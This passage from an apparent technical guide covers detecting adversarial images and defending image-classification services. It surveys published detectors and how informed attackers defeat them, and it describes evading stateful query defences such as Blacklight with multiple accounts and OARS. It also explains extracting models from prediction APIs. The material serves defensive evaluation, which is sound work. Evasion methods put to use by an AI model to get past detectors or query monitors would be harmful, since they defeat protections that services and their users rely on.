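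The detector may learn something unrelated to the attack. Suppose the team saves its simulated attacks as PNG files, while users mostly upload JPEGs. The detector could score almost perfectly by recognising traces of JPEG compression, then fail on real attacks that arrive as JPEGs. Processing clean and attacked images the same way removes this clue. If the detector flags clean images that have gone through the attack program with a perturbation budget of zero, it is detecting the program's processing rather than adversarial noise.

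### False alarms on ordinary blur and unusual images

All these scores measure whether an image is unusual, not whether someone has attacked it. A blurred photograph may lack detail that the classifier relies on, so that a little more smoothing changes the prediction. A picture of a rare object may have no close neighbours in the reference batch. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, light median smoothing lowered the classifier's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 94.84% to 89.29%. Smoothing therefore changed the classifier's answer for at least 5.5% of these pictures, any of which may set off a detector that looks for such changes.

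Zhou and colleagues tested this problem with CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs in the same ten classes. Nobody had attacked these pictures, but the covariance measure flagged 7.77% of batches and the variance measure 9.75%, both above the intended 5%. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because the new pictures come from a slightly different distribution. A screening service could see a similar rise in alarms, without any increase in attacks, after a popular phone changes its camera software.

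An acceptable average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. Suppose 5% of one million uploads are screenshots, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of them but only 0.5% of other pictures. It raises 5,000 false alarms on screenshots and 4,750 on everything else. The overall rate is just under the 1% target, but screenshots account for more than half of the false alarms.

To find such problems before release, the team can collect several kinds of clean images, such as screenshots, hand-drawn pictures, and blurred, dark or heavily compressed photos, and measure the false-alarm rate for each. After release, it should track alarms by image type and have moderators review a random sample of the flagged images. If alarms rise sharply and the sample contains only ordinary images, the team should update its clean reference data and reset the threshold.

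Raising the threshold can make a detector tolerate harmless variation. When Zhou and colleagues set it so that only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches raised alarms, both measures still caught more than 99.5% of batches made up of standard PGD attacks. They didn't repeat this test with a detector-aware attacker, who could exploit the extra tolerance. Exempting blurred pictures from alarms altogether would be even riskier, since the attackers behind the phishing pages deliberately blurred parts of their images.

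## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows about it

A detector's measured success rate depends on how much the simulated attacker knows, so each level of knowledge needs its own test. Someone who uploads a prohibited picture to the screening service may not know that it has a detector, may have read about the method in a research paper, or may have obtained a copy of the detector from a former employee.

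### Three stages of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested detectors against three kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | How the tester simulates the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | The classifier only | Run a strong attack on the classifier, then show the results to the detector |
| Partly informed | The type of detector and how the defenders trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data | Train a substitute detector on separate data, attack the substitute, then try the results on the real one |
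| Fully informed | The classifier, the detector and all their parameters | Search for images that fool the classifier and pass the detector at the same time |

A detector that fails against an unaware attacker will also fail against the other two attackers, who can ignore what they know. Passing this test shows only that the detector can recognise the traces of one attack program, which Carlini and Wagner expect of any serious detector.

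It makes sense to run the fully informed attack next. If a well-designed search finds nothing, attackers who know less should fail too, and the team can skip the remaining test. If the search succeeds, the detector gives little protection against anyone who has a copy of it, though it may still stop others.

The partly informed attack tests whether keeping the detector's parameters secret protects it. The tester splits the training data in half, trains one detector on each half, attacks the first and counts how many of the resulting images also get past the second. The more that do, the less secrecy helps. Even if few do, secrecy helps only until the parameters leak or someone builds a better substitute.

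Comparing the stages can also expose a faulty test, as when one of GeoDetect's scores did better against the attacker who knew more.

### The ten detectors of 2017

By 2017 most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and researchers had turned to detecting them instead. Carlini and Wagner examined the ten methods in the first seven papers to propose detectors. Three trained a neural network to recognise attacks. Three used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by the directions in which it varies most. Two compared statistical distributions, and two blurred the image or added randomness to the network.

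Carlini and Wagner attacked these detectors with their own L2 method, mostly on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They recorded how often the attack succeeded and how much more it had to change each image because of the detector. Some of their results were:

| Detector and data | Unaware attack | Fully informed attack | Average L2 change, without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label (Grosse and colleagues), MNIST | 98.5% detected | Always succeeded | 2.05, 2.26 |
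| Separate network (Gong and colleagues), MNIST | 98% detected | Always succeeded | 2.05, 2.31 |
| Network reading internal features (Metzen and colleagues), CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, 28% false alarms | Defeated the detector | 0.169, 0.227 |
| Randomised network (Feinman and colleagues), MNIST | 75% detected | 98% succeeded | 2.05, 3.68 |

The detector in the first row looked excellent against unaware attackers, but informed attackers beat it every time with only about 10% more distortion. The partly informed attack needed only 4% more distortion and succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as against an undefended network, so secrecy would not have protected the detector.

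On CIFAR-10, the detectors in the first two rows failed even against attackers who didn't know about them. Catching 70% of attacks meant flagging 40% of normal images. At those rates, the screening service would raise about 400,000 false alarms a day to catch 70 attacks. Neither Grosse and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues had claimed their methods worked on CIFAR-10.

One of the PCA detectors worked on MNIST because of a quirk of the dataset rather than a general property of attacks. Each MNIST digit sits in the centre of a larger black square, so the pixels at the border are almost always zero. The attacks changed those pixels, and the detector responded to the changes. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between normal and attacked images.

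The randomised network did best. It switches off random parts of the classifier, repeats the prediction and raises an alarm if the answers vary too much. In the first fully informed test, it still caught 60% of attacks, enough to seem fairly robust. Carlini and Wagner then worked out why the attack's search often failed and changed its objective, after which it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, evading the detector required changes about five times as large, but people still couldn't see them.

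Five of the ten methods gave no extra robustness against a fully informed attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. Several designers had tested their detectors only against weak attacks. These detectors are now of historical interest, but the staged test remains useful because it requires no assumption about how a detector works.

### Tramèr's reduction

The failure of ten early methods doesn't rule out a better one. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a robust detector could turn it into a robust classifier, given unlimited computing time.

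A system that can either label an image or reject it is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within ε of x. Rejecting the unaltered x counts as an error, so a system can't succeed by rejecting everything.

Tramèr builds a classifier from this system as follows. Let x̂ be an upload that may be an altered version of x:

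1. Run the system on x̂. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and use that image's label. If there is none, guess.

This classifier is robust at ε/2 wherever the original system was robust at ε. Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the system accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search must find an image that the system accepts, because x itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of x̂. Any image x′ that the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x. The system correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of x, so the label of x′ is correct.

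The same halving occurs in error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in each group but can correct only one.

Nobody could run this classifier in practice. With ε at 8 brightness levels, step 2 searches every image within 4 levels of the upload. For a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the number of such images has more than 2,900 digits. But building the classifier takes no more training data than building the detector did.

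Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an upload if any image within ε/2 of it would get a different label. If it wrongly accepted an attacked image x̂ at distance ε from x, every image within ε/2 of x̂ would have the same wrong label, including the one halfway between x and x̂. But that image is ε/2 from x, so the classifier must label it correctly.

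This detector rejects many ordinary images. Adding it to the invented classifier B from the security evaluation curve would raise accuracy under an 8-level attack from 55% to 73%, but lower accuracy on unaltered images from 89% to 73%. If the same rates held for ordinary uploads, the service would reject about 160,000 more of them a day.

### Checking a claim against the reduction

The reduction gives a quick way to test whether a detector's results are believable. The reader first adds up its errors:

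robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + miss rate + ordinary error rate)

The result is also the accuracy that the impractical classifier would have at half the budget, so readers can compare it with the best real classifiers. For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector with at most 20% false alarms, at most 19% misses and a 5% ordinary error rate at an L2 budget of 4.0. These figures imply a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.0, but the best one Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that budget.

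He checked 14 published detectors this way, and 12 implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art:

| Detector | Data and budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Xu and colleagues (feature squeezing) | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
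| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Either the designers of these 12 detectors had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification, or their attacks were too weak. Tramèr thought the second more likely, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks. Passing the check doesn't prove that a detector works, since a modest claim can also be wrong. The comparison also needs up-to-date records. On CIFAR-10, the best figure on RobustBench is now 75.28% at 8 brightness levels, so a detector with a much higher figure at 16 levels would deserve the same suspicion.

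Certified results match the prediction closely. A proof method for classifiers guaranteed 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks of 4 levels, and one for detectors guaranteed 37% against attacks of 8. A detector may therefore handle attacks about twice as large as a classifier can at the same accuracy. This is a real benefit, but far smaller than many papers had implied.

Tramèr's argument for scepticism also rests on a judgement that the theorem doesn't prove. The constructed classifier needs an enormous amount of computing time for each image, and he knew of no way to gain robustness through computing time alone. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) later stated that detecting adversarial inputs and correcting for them are equivalent for classification, under their definitions, but not for generative tasks. The abstract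 of the October 2026 revision, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, now by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), omits the equivalence and describes a proof that a defence which does extra computation after seeing an input can be stronger than any fixed model. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and concerns generative tasks, so it doesn't remove the doubt about the 12 image detectors, but it does make Tramèr's general judgement less certain.

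Rejection may also help when combined with other methods. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) applied Tramèr's result to systems that both reject inputs and adapt to the unlabelled images they receive. It found that such systems can need fewer training examples to become robust.

The reduction requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a sticker, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't obey it, so the reduction doesn't apply to sticker detectors. It also can't be used to check a paper that reports only an AUC, because the formula needs a false-alarm rate and a miss rate at one threshold.

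### The price of a guarantee

A certified detector avoids the uncertainty of attack tests. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases its detector on the margin, the lead of the classifier's top label over the runner-up. Before an attack on a correctly classified image, the wrong label has no lead. If the classifier's scores can change only at a limited rate as the image changes, an attack within the budget can give the wrong label only a small lead. The detector rejects every image whose margin is below the largest lead such an attack could produce, and it needs no information about the attack.

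The method also rejects ordinary images with small margins. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, one version flagged 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training widened the margins and cut this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. At the screening service, a 32.2% rate would mean about 322,000 false alarms a day. Another test, on a larger network, gave only 3.6% false alarms, but with a budget of 0.1. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image, a change of that size alters each color value by less than a tenth of a brightness level.

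The guarantee is complete only when the defenders know a valid limit on how fast the scores can change. For most standard networks, the known limits are too loose to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each image. On one standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack in the tests, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of those attacks.

### Three detectors from late 2026

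Arash Vashagh and Roozbeh Razavi-Far of the University of New Brunswick in Canada published three detectors in October and November 2026. They tested each against fully informed attackers, which few of the 2017 papers had done, but the tests still have gaps.

A detector that reads a classifier's internal features stops working when the team replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses this problem. It takes features from four depths of the network, condenses each set to 128 numbers and measures how similar the four sets are. A small network uses the pattern of similarities to decide whether the image is adversarial. For a new classifier, the team keeps the small network and trains only a translation step, which adjusts the new features using the old classifier's features as a guide. The service therefore has to run both classifiers on every upload.

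GraphRectify had an average AUC of 87.7% against informed attacks of up to 8 brightness levels, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. With only 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better, with an average AUC of 78.9% compared with 76.4% for GraphRectify.

The results for individual attacks suggest that 87.7% is too high. The AUC was 83.6% under a one-step attack, 87.4% under 20 steps of PGD and 91.2% under a 100-step attack, although a longer search should make detection harder. All the attacks gave equal, fixed weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. The extra steps in the longer attacks may have gone toward fooling the classifier, which was right on only 9% of attacked images.

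*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes the second detector, a separate network called a verifier. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier, then trains on images that fool the classifier, are hard for the verifier to judge and produce internal activity like that of normal images from the wrong class. The training method creates this resemblance using activation signatures, which are patterns of internal activity typical of each class. For each new image, the classifier chooses a label and the verifier estimates that label's probability. If the classifier chooses "allowed" and the verifier gives that label a probability of 30%, the suspicion score is 70%.

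At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the verifier missed 57% of informed L∞ attacks of up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 51% on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs. Simpler detectors did much worse, missing 97% to 100% of the attacks tailored to each of them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the verifier caught only 21.5% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

An experiment that removed parts of the method showed that the improvement came from training on informed attacks. On CIFAR-10, 57% of attacks got through the full method. That rose to 99.8% without this training and fell to 51% without the signatures. The signatures therefore made detection slightly worse, but they improved the verifier's accuracy on ordinary images.

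With an L2 budget of 3.0, 96% of attacks got through on CIFAR-10 but only 38% on STL-10. Image size may explain much of this gap. Spread evenly, the budget allows each value in a 32 by 32 image to change by about 14 brightness levels, but by fewer than 5 in a 96 by 96 image, the original size of STL-10 images. The L2 test on CIFAR-10 was therefore much harsher than the 8-level test.

Tramèr's formula gives no reason to doubt the verifier's results. The CIFAR-10 classifier has an error rate of 7%, so the complete system has a robust accuracy of at least about 30% at a budget of 8 levels. That is modest, since the network that Mądry and colleagues hardened in 2017 reached 45.8% at the same budget without a detector, though it was less accurate on ordinary images.

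The third detector, from *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), uses models like CLIP to measure how well each picture matches 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. It summarises the responses in 43 numbers, such as how evenly the matches are spread across subjects and how much they change when the picture shifts slightly. A small network uses these numbers to decide whether the picture is adversarial. The method takes about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for a check of the model's confidence.

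Against attackers who didn't know about the detector, the AUC ranged from 91.0% to 99.95%. The AUC stayed above 90% when the researchers trained the detector only on PGD and tested it on other attacks. Against attackers who knew about the detector, it fell to between 76.9% and 86.0%. Scores based on distance and density, like those GeoDetect uses, did worse, at 61.7% to 78.4%. The researchers describe the informed attack only briefly, so it is hard to judge how thorough it was.

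| | GraphRectify | Signature-guided verifier | Response profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware attacker | Not reported | Not reported | AUC 91.0–99.95% |
| Partly informed attacker | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fully informed attacker | AUC 87.7% on average | AUC 79–81% under L∞; 39–47% detected at 5% false alarms | AUC 76.9–86.0% |
| Other gaps | Only one L∞ budget; no detection rate at a set false-alarm rate | Poor L2 results on two of three data sets | Informed attack on one model and two data sets; no detection rate for it |

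The AUCs can't be used to rank the three detectors, because the models and attacks differ. None of the papers includes tests with stickers or crops, which may matter more to a screening service than faint noise.

### A checklist for published detectors

A team that is considering a detector can ask these questions about its evaluation:

1. Did the testers attack the classifier and the detector together? If they didn't, the detection rate applies only to unaware attackers.
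2. Was the informed attack strong enough? More steps, a larger budget or more knowledge should not make detection easier. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a further check. The tester slightly modifies the network so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example. An attack that can't find these examples is too weak to show that the original network is robust.
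3. What is the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate? Carlini and Wagner ask for at least the rate at 1% false alarms. They point out that 60% accuracy can describe a very useful detector, if it catches many attacks without a single false alarm, or a useless one that flags most normal images. A service with few attacks needs figures at 0.1% or lower.
4. Does Tramèr's formula imply a record-breaking classifier? If so, the team should look for a weakness in the attack before believing the result.
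5. Is the budget sensible? Raghuram and colleagues also tested a detector on MNIST with an L2 budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could simply have turned one digit into another.
6. Does the detector work on more than handwritten digits, and on the kinds of change that real attackers make?
7. Did simpler methods face equally strong attacks? Without that comparison, nobody can tell which part of a complicated detector is useful, as the experiment without signatures showed.
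8. Can outsiders repeat the test? Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of their ten detectors because the designers had not released their code.

Few papers will pass every question. For the screening service, a failure on the first three should rule out any claim of robustness. A failure on the sixth is a reason to run more tests on the service's own images.

### Worst-case tests and the attacker's costs

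Almost every detector fails against a fully informed attack. Some practitioners think this standard is too strict, because a detector can be useful even if an expert can evade it. In an interview for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), one practitioner described common criminals who used gaps in AI systems for semi-automated fraud, probably without knowing that adversarial machine learning existed. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the cropped and blurred phishing pages. Biggio and Roli argue for proactive defence but accept that reacting to past attacks may be more convenient in some applications.

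Worst-case tests are justified because an attack is difficult only for the first person to build it. Once someone has turned it into a program, others can use it without understanding it. Knowing a detector's type can also be enough to get past it, since 98% of the partly informed attacks evaded the detector with the extra label. AI agents further reduce the expertise an attacker needs. In the July 2025 tests by Carlini and colleagues, agents broke 37% of real defences, up from 13% four months earlier.

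People who argue that a detector makes attacks harder also need to measure something that would hinder an attacker, such as needing extra accounts, spending extra days on the work or having to damage the picture visibly. Carlini and Wagner measured extra distortion, but a change five times as large doesn't hinder the attacker if nobody can see it.

For the screening service, the choice depends on how many attackers adapt. Take the threshold from the earlier cost estimate that catches 80% of attacks with 0.1% false alarms. Suppose the detector catches only 10% of the attacks that people have tailored to it:

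| Share of attacks tailored to the detector | Overall detection rate | Net saving per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | $900 |
| 50% | 45% | about $290 |
| 73% | 29% | about $0 |
| 100% | 10% | −$325 |

The detector is worth using until nearly three quarters of the attacks are tailored to it. A team can therefore reasonably deploy a detector that fails when tested against a fully informed attacker, provided the team describes it as a filter for ordinary attackers and keeps checking how many attacks get through. Successful attacks don't set off the detector's alarms, so moderators have to look for them in a random sample of accepted images.

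Reducing the average damage from attacks matters little if a single success could be disastrous, as when a face-recognition system controls entry to a secure building. In such cases, whether the detector can be the main defence should depend on how it performs against a fully informed attacker.

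## Watching sequences of queries and limiting what answers reveal

A black-box attacker may need thousands of uploads to find one adversarial example, and most of those uploads are slight variations on each other. A detector that examines each input alone misses this pattern, but a service that stores past uploads can look for it.

A competitor can also use queries to copy the model, and those queries need not resemble each other. To defend against this, the service can also limit what each answer reveals.

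### Why an attacker's queries resemble each other

Black-box attacks advance in small steps, and the final image must lie close to the original. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive queries in attacks on ImageNet pictures were, on average, 20 to 380 times closer together than two randomly chosen pictures.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed an early defence that uses this similarity. For each upload, the service calculates a nearest-neighbour distance like GeoDetect's, but to the 50 most similar earlier uploads from the same account. If the distance is too small, it bans the account.

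When a defense keeps a separate query history for each account, an attacker can evade it by dividing the queries among several accounts. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) did this with six standard attacks in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. The attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time and needed between 2 and 21 accounts.

### How Blacklight matches fingerprints

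Blacklight compares each upload with recent uploads from every account. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, it works as follows:

1. Round each of the 3,072 colour values to coarse steps of 50 brightness levels, so that most faint changes disappear.
2. Write the values in a row and take every run of 20 consecutive values. This gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. Turn each run into a number with a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The service mixes in a secret value so that attackers can't predict the result.
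4. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the picture's fingerprint.
5. Reject the upload if more than 25 of its 50 numbers match those of any stored fingerprint.

If one colour value changes enough to alter its rounded value, only 20 of the 3,053 runs change. This replaces an average of about 0.33 numbers in the fingerprint, so two similar pictures still match. Lowering the threshold from 25 to 15 caught more attacks that used large perturbations, but raised the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 from about zero to 0.74%.

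Li and colleagues ran five attacks on four image collections, and Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. Detection usually took two to seven queries, although it took 19 to 48 for the slow Boundary attack. A detected attacker can continue from another account, so Blacklight rejects each matching query. It flagged at least 95% of the queries in every attack except Boundary. With these rejections, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

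The service clears its stored fingerprints daily to save space. An attacker could pause after each rejection and resume after the next reset, but the fastest attack would then take 1,092 days.

### Attackers who learn from rejections

An attacker can also learn from a rejection that two queries were too similar. Feng and colleagues used this information in a method called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). The attacker first sends test queries with different amounts of noise to find how far apart queries must be to avoid rejection. In the main attack, the attacker takes steps of about that size and redraws any step whose query the service rejects.

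None of the unmodified attacks succeeded against Blacklight. With OARS, these were some of the results, where the query counts are averages over successful attacks:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 99% succeeded, 1,540 queries | 100% succeeded, 10,551 queries |
| SurFree | Label only | 81% succeeded, 145 queries | 93% succeeded, 1,006 queries |
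| Boundary | Label only | 98% succeeded, 3,302 queries | 38% succeeded, 4,262 queries |

The SurFree result is the most worrying for the screening service, which returns only labels. At 50 uploads per account per day, an attacker with about 20 accounts could make the 1,006 queries in one day. Blacklight made attacks only slightly more expensive. NES needed about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 model, so the extra queries would cost less than $1 at typical commercial prices. The largest extra cost in the experiments was about $18.

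A stricter matching rule raised Blacklight's false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, or from about 2,000 to 9,000 harmless uploads a day at the screening service, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of similarity measures. Better settings alone would therefore not remove the trade-off between detection and false alarms.

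### Using the order of the model's scores

Similarity alone can't distinguish an attack from a security camera that sends nearly identical frames. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) describes a method that also examines how the model's scores change from one query to the next. It uses the order of the queries, not the time between them.

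The first phase resembles Blacklight but uses coarser rounding and more randomness. It adds a secret shift to the pixel values, rounds some of them up at random and compares randomly chosen runs. It then groups similar queries and keeps them in order. The second phase begins once a group has 15 queries.

The second phase takes the label that the model gave the first picture in the group and lists the probability of that label for every picture. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the probabilities tend to drift. In harmless camera footage, Lee and colleagues expect them to vary without a pattern. They check for a pattern with the Ljung–Box test:

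Q = n(n + 2) × Σ ρₖ² / (n − k), summed over k = 1 to h

Here n is the number of probabilities, ρₖ is the correlation between each probability and the one k places earlier, and h is the largest gap tested. A high Q is unlikely if the order is random. Suppose 15 probabilities fall steadily from 95% to 53%, and h is 1. Then ρ₁ is 0.8 and Q is 15 × 17 × 0.64 / 14, or about 11.7. Chance would produce a value that high about 0.06% of the time. This is well below the 2.5% threshold, so the method would flag the group. The service can run this test even if it shows users only labels, because it has the probabilities internally.

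To test the method, the researchers hid attack queries among 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera frames. These are averages over five attacks:

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries flagged | CIFAR-10: false-positive rate | ImageNet: attack queries flagged | ImageNet: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
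| Two-phase method | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The two-phase method's false-positive rate on ImageNet ranged from 3% to 9%, depending on the attack. The paper defines this rate in two ways, as the share of harmless queries flagged and as the share of flagged queries that were harmless. Under the first definition, a 6% rate would give the screening service about 60,000 false alarms a day, although the service probably receives fewer near-identical pictures than the test contained.

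The camera frames in this test were in random order, which would hide any natural drift in their scores. A second test used successive frames. For each image collection, the method flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of 300 harmless ones, which included 100 camera sequences. Blacklight also flagged every attack, but it wrongly flagged 197 of the harmless sequences for CIFAR-10 and 190 for ImageNet.

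The second phase can't catch attacks that finish in fewer than 15 queries. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary Square Attack beat PIHA, another fingerprint defence, on 29% of CIFAR-10 images, with an average of three queries.

### Does evasion require conspicuous noise?

Lee and colleagues argue that evading their first phase takes so much noise that the attack becomes useless. On CIFAR-10, OARS had to vary pixel values by up to about 14 brightness levels, compared with 6.5 against Blacklight. On ImageNet it needed about 18, compared with 8. With the first phase alone, two OARS attacks on 20 images from each dataset produced no adversarial examples within 50,000 queries.

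The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence, because the same OARS attacks also failed every time against Blacklight. Feng and colleagues had used these attacks to beat Blacklight on 82% and 98% of CIFAR-10 images, so the newer test probably used a weaker version of them. The ImageNet result is more informative, because the attacks beat Blacklight on 35% and 55% of images. However, the test left out NES and SurFree, the two OARS attacks that had worked best against Blacklight on ImageNet.

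None of these experiments tested an attack designed to defeat the second phase. An attacker who needs answers to a batch of similar pictures might send them in random order, or mix in pictures chosen to hide the drift. Conspicuous noise in the earlier queries also matters less than the argument suggests, because only the final image has to look normal. The earlier noise hurts the attacker only if it makes the answers uninformative.

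Lee and colleagues found a way past Blacklight that does not require many test queries first. They changed one randomly chosen value in each block of 20 by a full rounding step, which alters most of the runs but only about 5% of the values. A Boundary attack with this change produced an adversarial example.

### Practical limits of remembering queries

Comparing uploads across all accounts stops attackers from avoiding detection by switching accounts, and it takes little storage. Li and colleagues estimate that a million fingerprints, one day's uploads for the screening service, occupy about 2 GB. Keeping fingerprints longer would make it harder for attackers to wait until they are cleared, but would also increase the number of old pictures a harmless upload might match.

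The hashes show which accounts uploaded similar pictures, but don't reveal the pictures themselves. Moderators would also need the pictures to investigate a suspected attack. The team should therefore decide in advance how long to keep the hashes and pictures and who may see them.

Harmless repeats are a bigger problem for a service whose users share popular pictures. An exact repost has the same fingerprint as the original, so Blacklight would reject it. The service could instead return its earlier decision, which gives an attacker no new information. Compressed or slightly cropped copies are harder to handle because they can look like steps in an attack. Sending all of them to moderators would be expensive, and rejecting them would annoy many users.

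Remembering queries also doesn't stop an attacker who prepares the attack on a substitute model and uploads only the result. Li and colleagues treat this as a separate threat and recommend combining Blacklight with adversarial training. If the attacker trains the substitute on the service's answers, the queries can be varied, ordinary pictures, which a similarity check won't flag.

### How answers reveal a model

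Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, extracted models from commercial prediction services, partly by solving equations. The three-feature classifier from the simulated attack shows how this works. Its score is s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5. Suppose the service converts the score to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and returns it. The attacker can recover the score as s = ln(p/(1 − p)), so four queries reveal all four numbers in the formula:

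| Query | Exact probability | Recovered score | Rounded probability | Score from rounded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.378 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.818 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.182 | −1.5 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first query gives the constant, −0.5. Subtracting it from the other three scores gives the weights 2, −1 and 0.5. If the service rounds its probabilities to one decimal place, the attacker gets about 1.79, −0.98 and 0.41, with a constant of −0.41. This copy is less accurate, but its weights all have the right signs, so the fast gradient sign method produces the same adversarial example as before.

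Returning only labels makes extraction slower. The attacker can hold x₂ and x₃ fixed and repeatedly halve the range of x₁ to find where the label changes. Ten queries locate that point to within 0.001. Three such searches reveal the weights up to a common scale, which is enough to reproduce every label, so the attack takes about 30 queries instead of 4. A deep network has far too many parameters for this method, so attackers train an imitation on its answers instead. Tramèr and colleagues found that these attacks are less effective when the attacker receives only labels, but can still do harm.

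### Information laundering

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Information Laundering for Model Privacy*, proposed making random changes on the way into the model and on the way out. The service changes a query X into X̃, the model answers X̃ with Ỹ, and the service changes Ỹ into the published answer Y. The designer chooses the probabilities of these changes to minimise:

average D_KL(honest answers, published answers) + β₁ I(X; X̃) + β₂ I(Y; Ỹ)

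D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the published answers differ from those of the original model. Keeping it low keeps the service useful. The term I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent. The weights β₁ and β₂ set the balance between divergence and mutual information. If both are zero, the service returns the original model's answers unchanged, and if either is very large, its answers barely depend on the queries.

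Suppose a classifier has two equally common labels and the service changes only its answers. The best rule is then to publish the honest label with a probability k that satisfies ln(k/(1 − k)) = 1/(β₂k). For β₂ = 1, k is about 0.78, so the service reverses 22% of its decisions, which lowers a classifier's accuracy from 90% to about 73%. If the service makes a new random choice each time, an attacker can send the same query nine times, take the majority answer and recover the honest label 97% of the time. Giving repeated queries the same answer would prevent this, but the service would have to store past queries.

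Wang and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that sorts messages into four topics:

| β₂ | Accuracy of published answers | Agreement between a retrained copy and the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 100% |
| 1 | 64% | 86% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% |
| 5 | 45% | 68% |

They call the first measure "leakage" and the second "utility". If the concern is copying, the labels seem reversed, because honest users want accurate answers and a copier wants a model that agrees with the original. At β₂ = 1, the original is right on 79% of messages and the copy agrees with it on 86%, so the copy must be right on at least 65%, slightly more than the 64% that users of the laundered service get. Training on many noisy answers averages out much of the noise, which a user asking a single question cannot do.

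The comparison with simpler random noise has the same problem. At β₂ = 2, users of the model protected by information laundering got 53% accuracy, and a copy reached 78% agreement. With one setting of the simpler noise, the figures were 62% and 79%. The lower accuracy under laundering mainly hurts users, though Wang and colleagues count it as better privacy. The experiment therefore doesn't show that laundering can prevent copying while keeping answers acceptably accurate for users.

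The alternatives have weaknesses too, but most do less damage to the answers:

| Defence | Cost to honest users | How a copier can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit per account | Small if well above normal use | Open more accounts |
| Labels without scores | No measure of confidence | Send more queries |
| Rounded scores | Slightly less detail | Accept a less exact copy |
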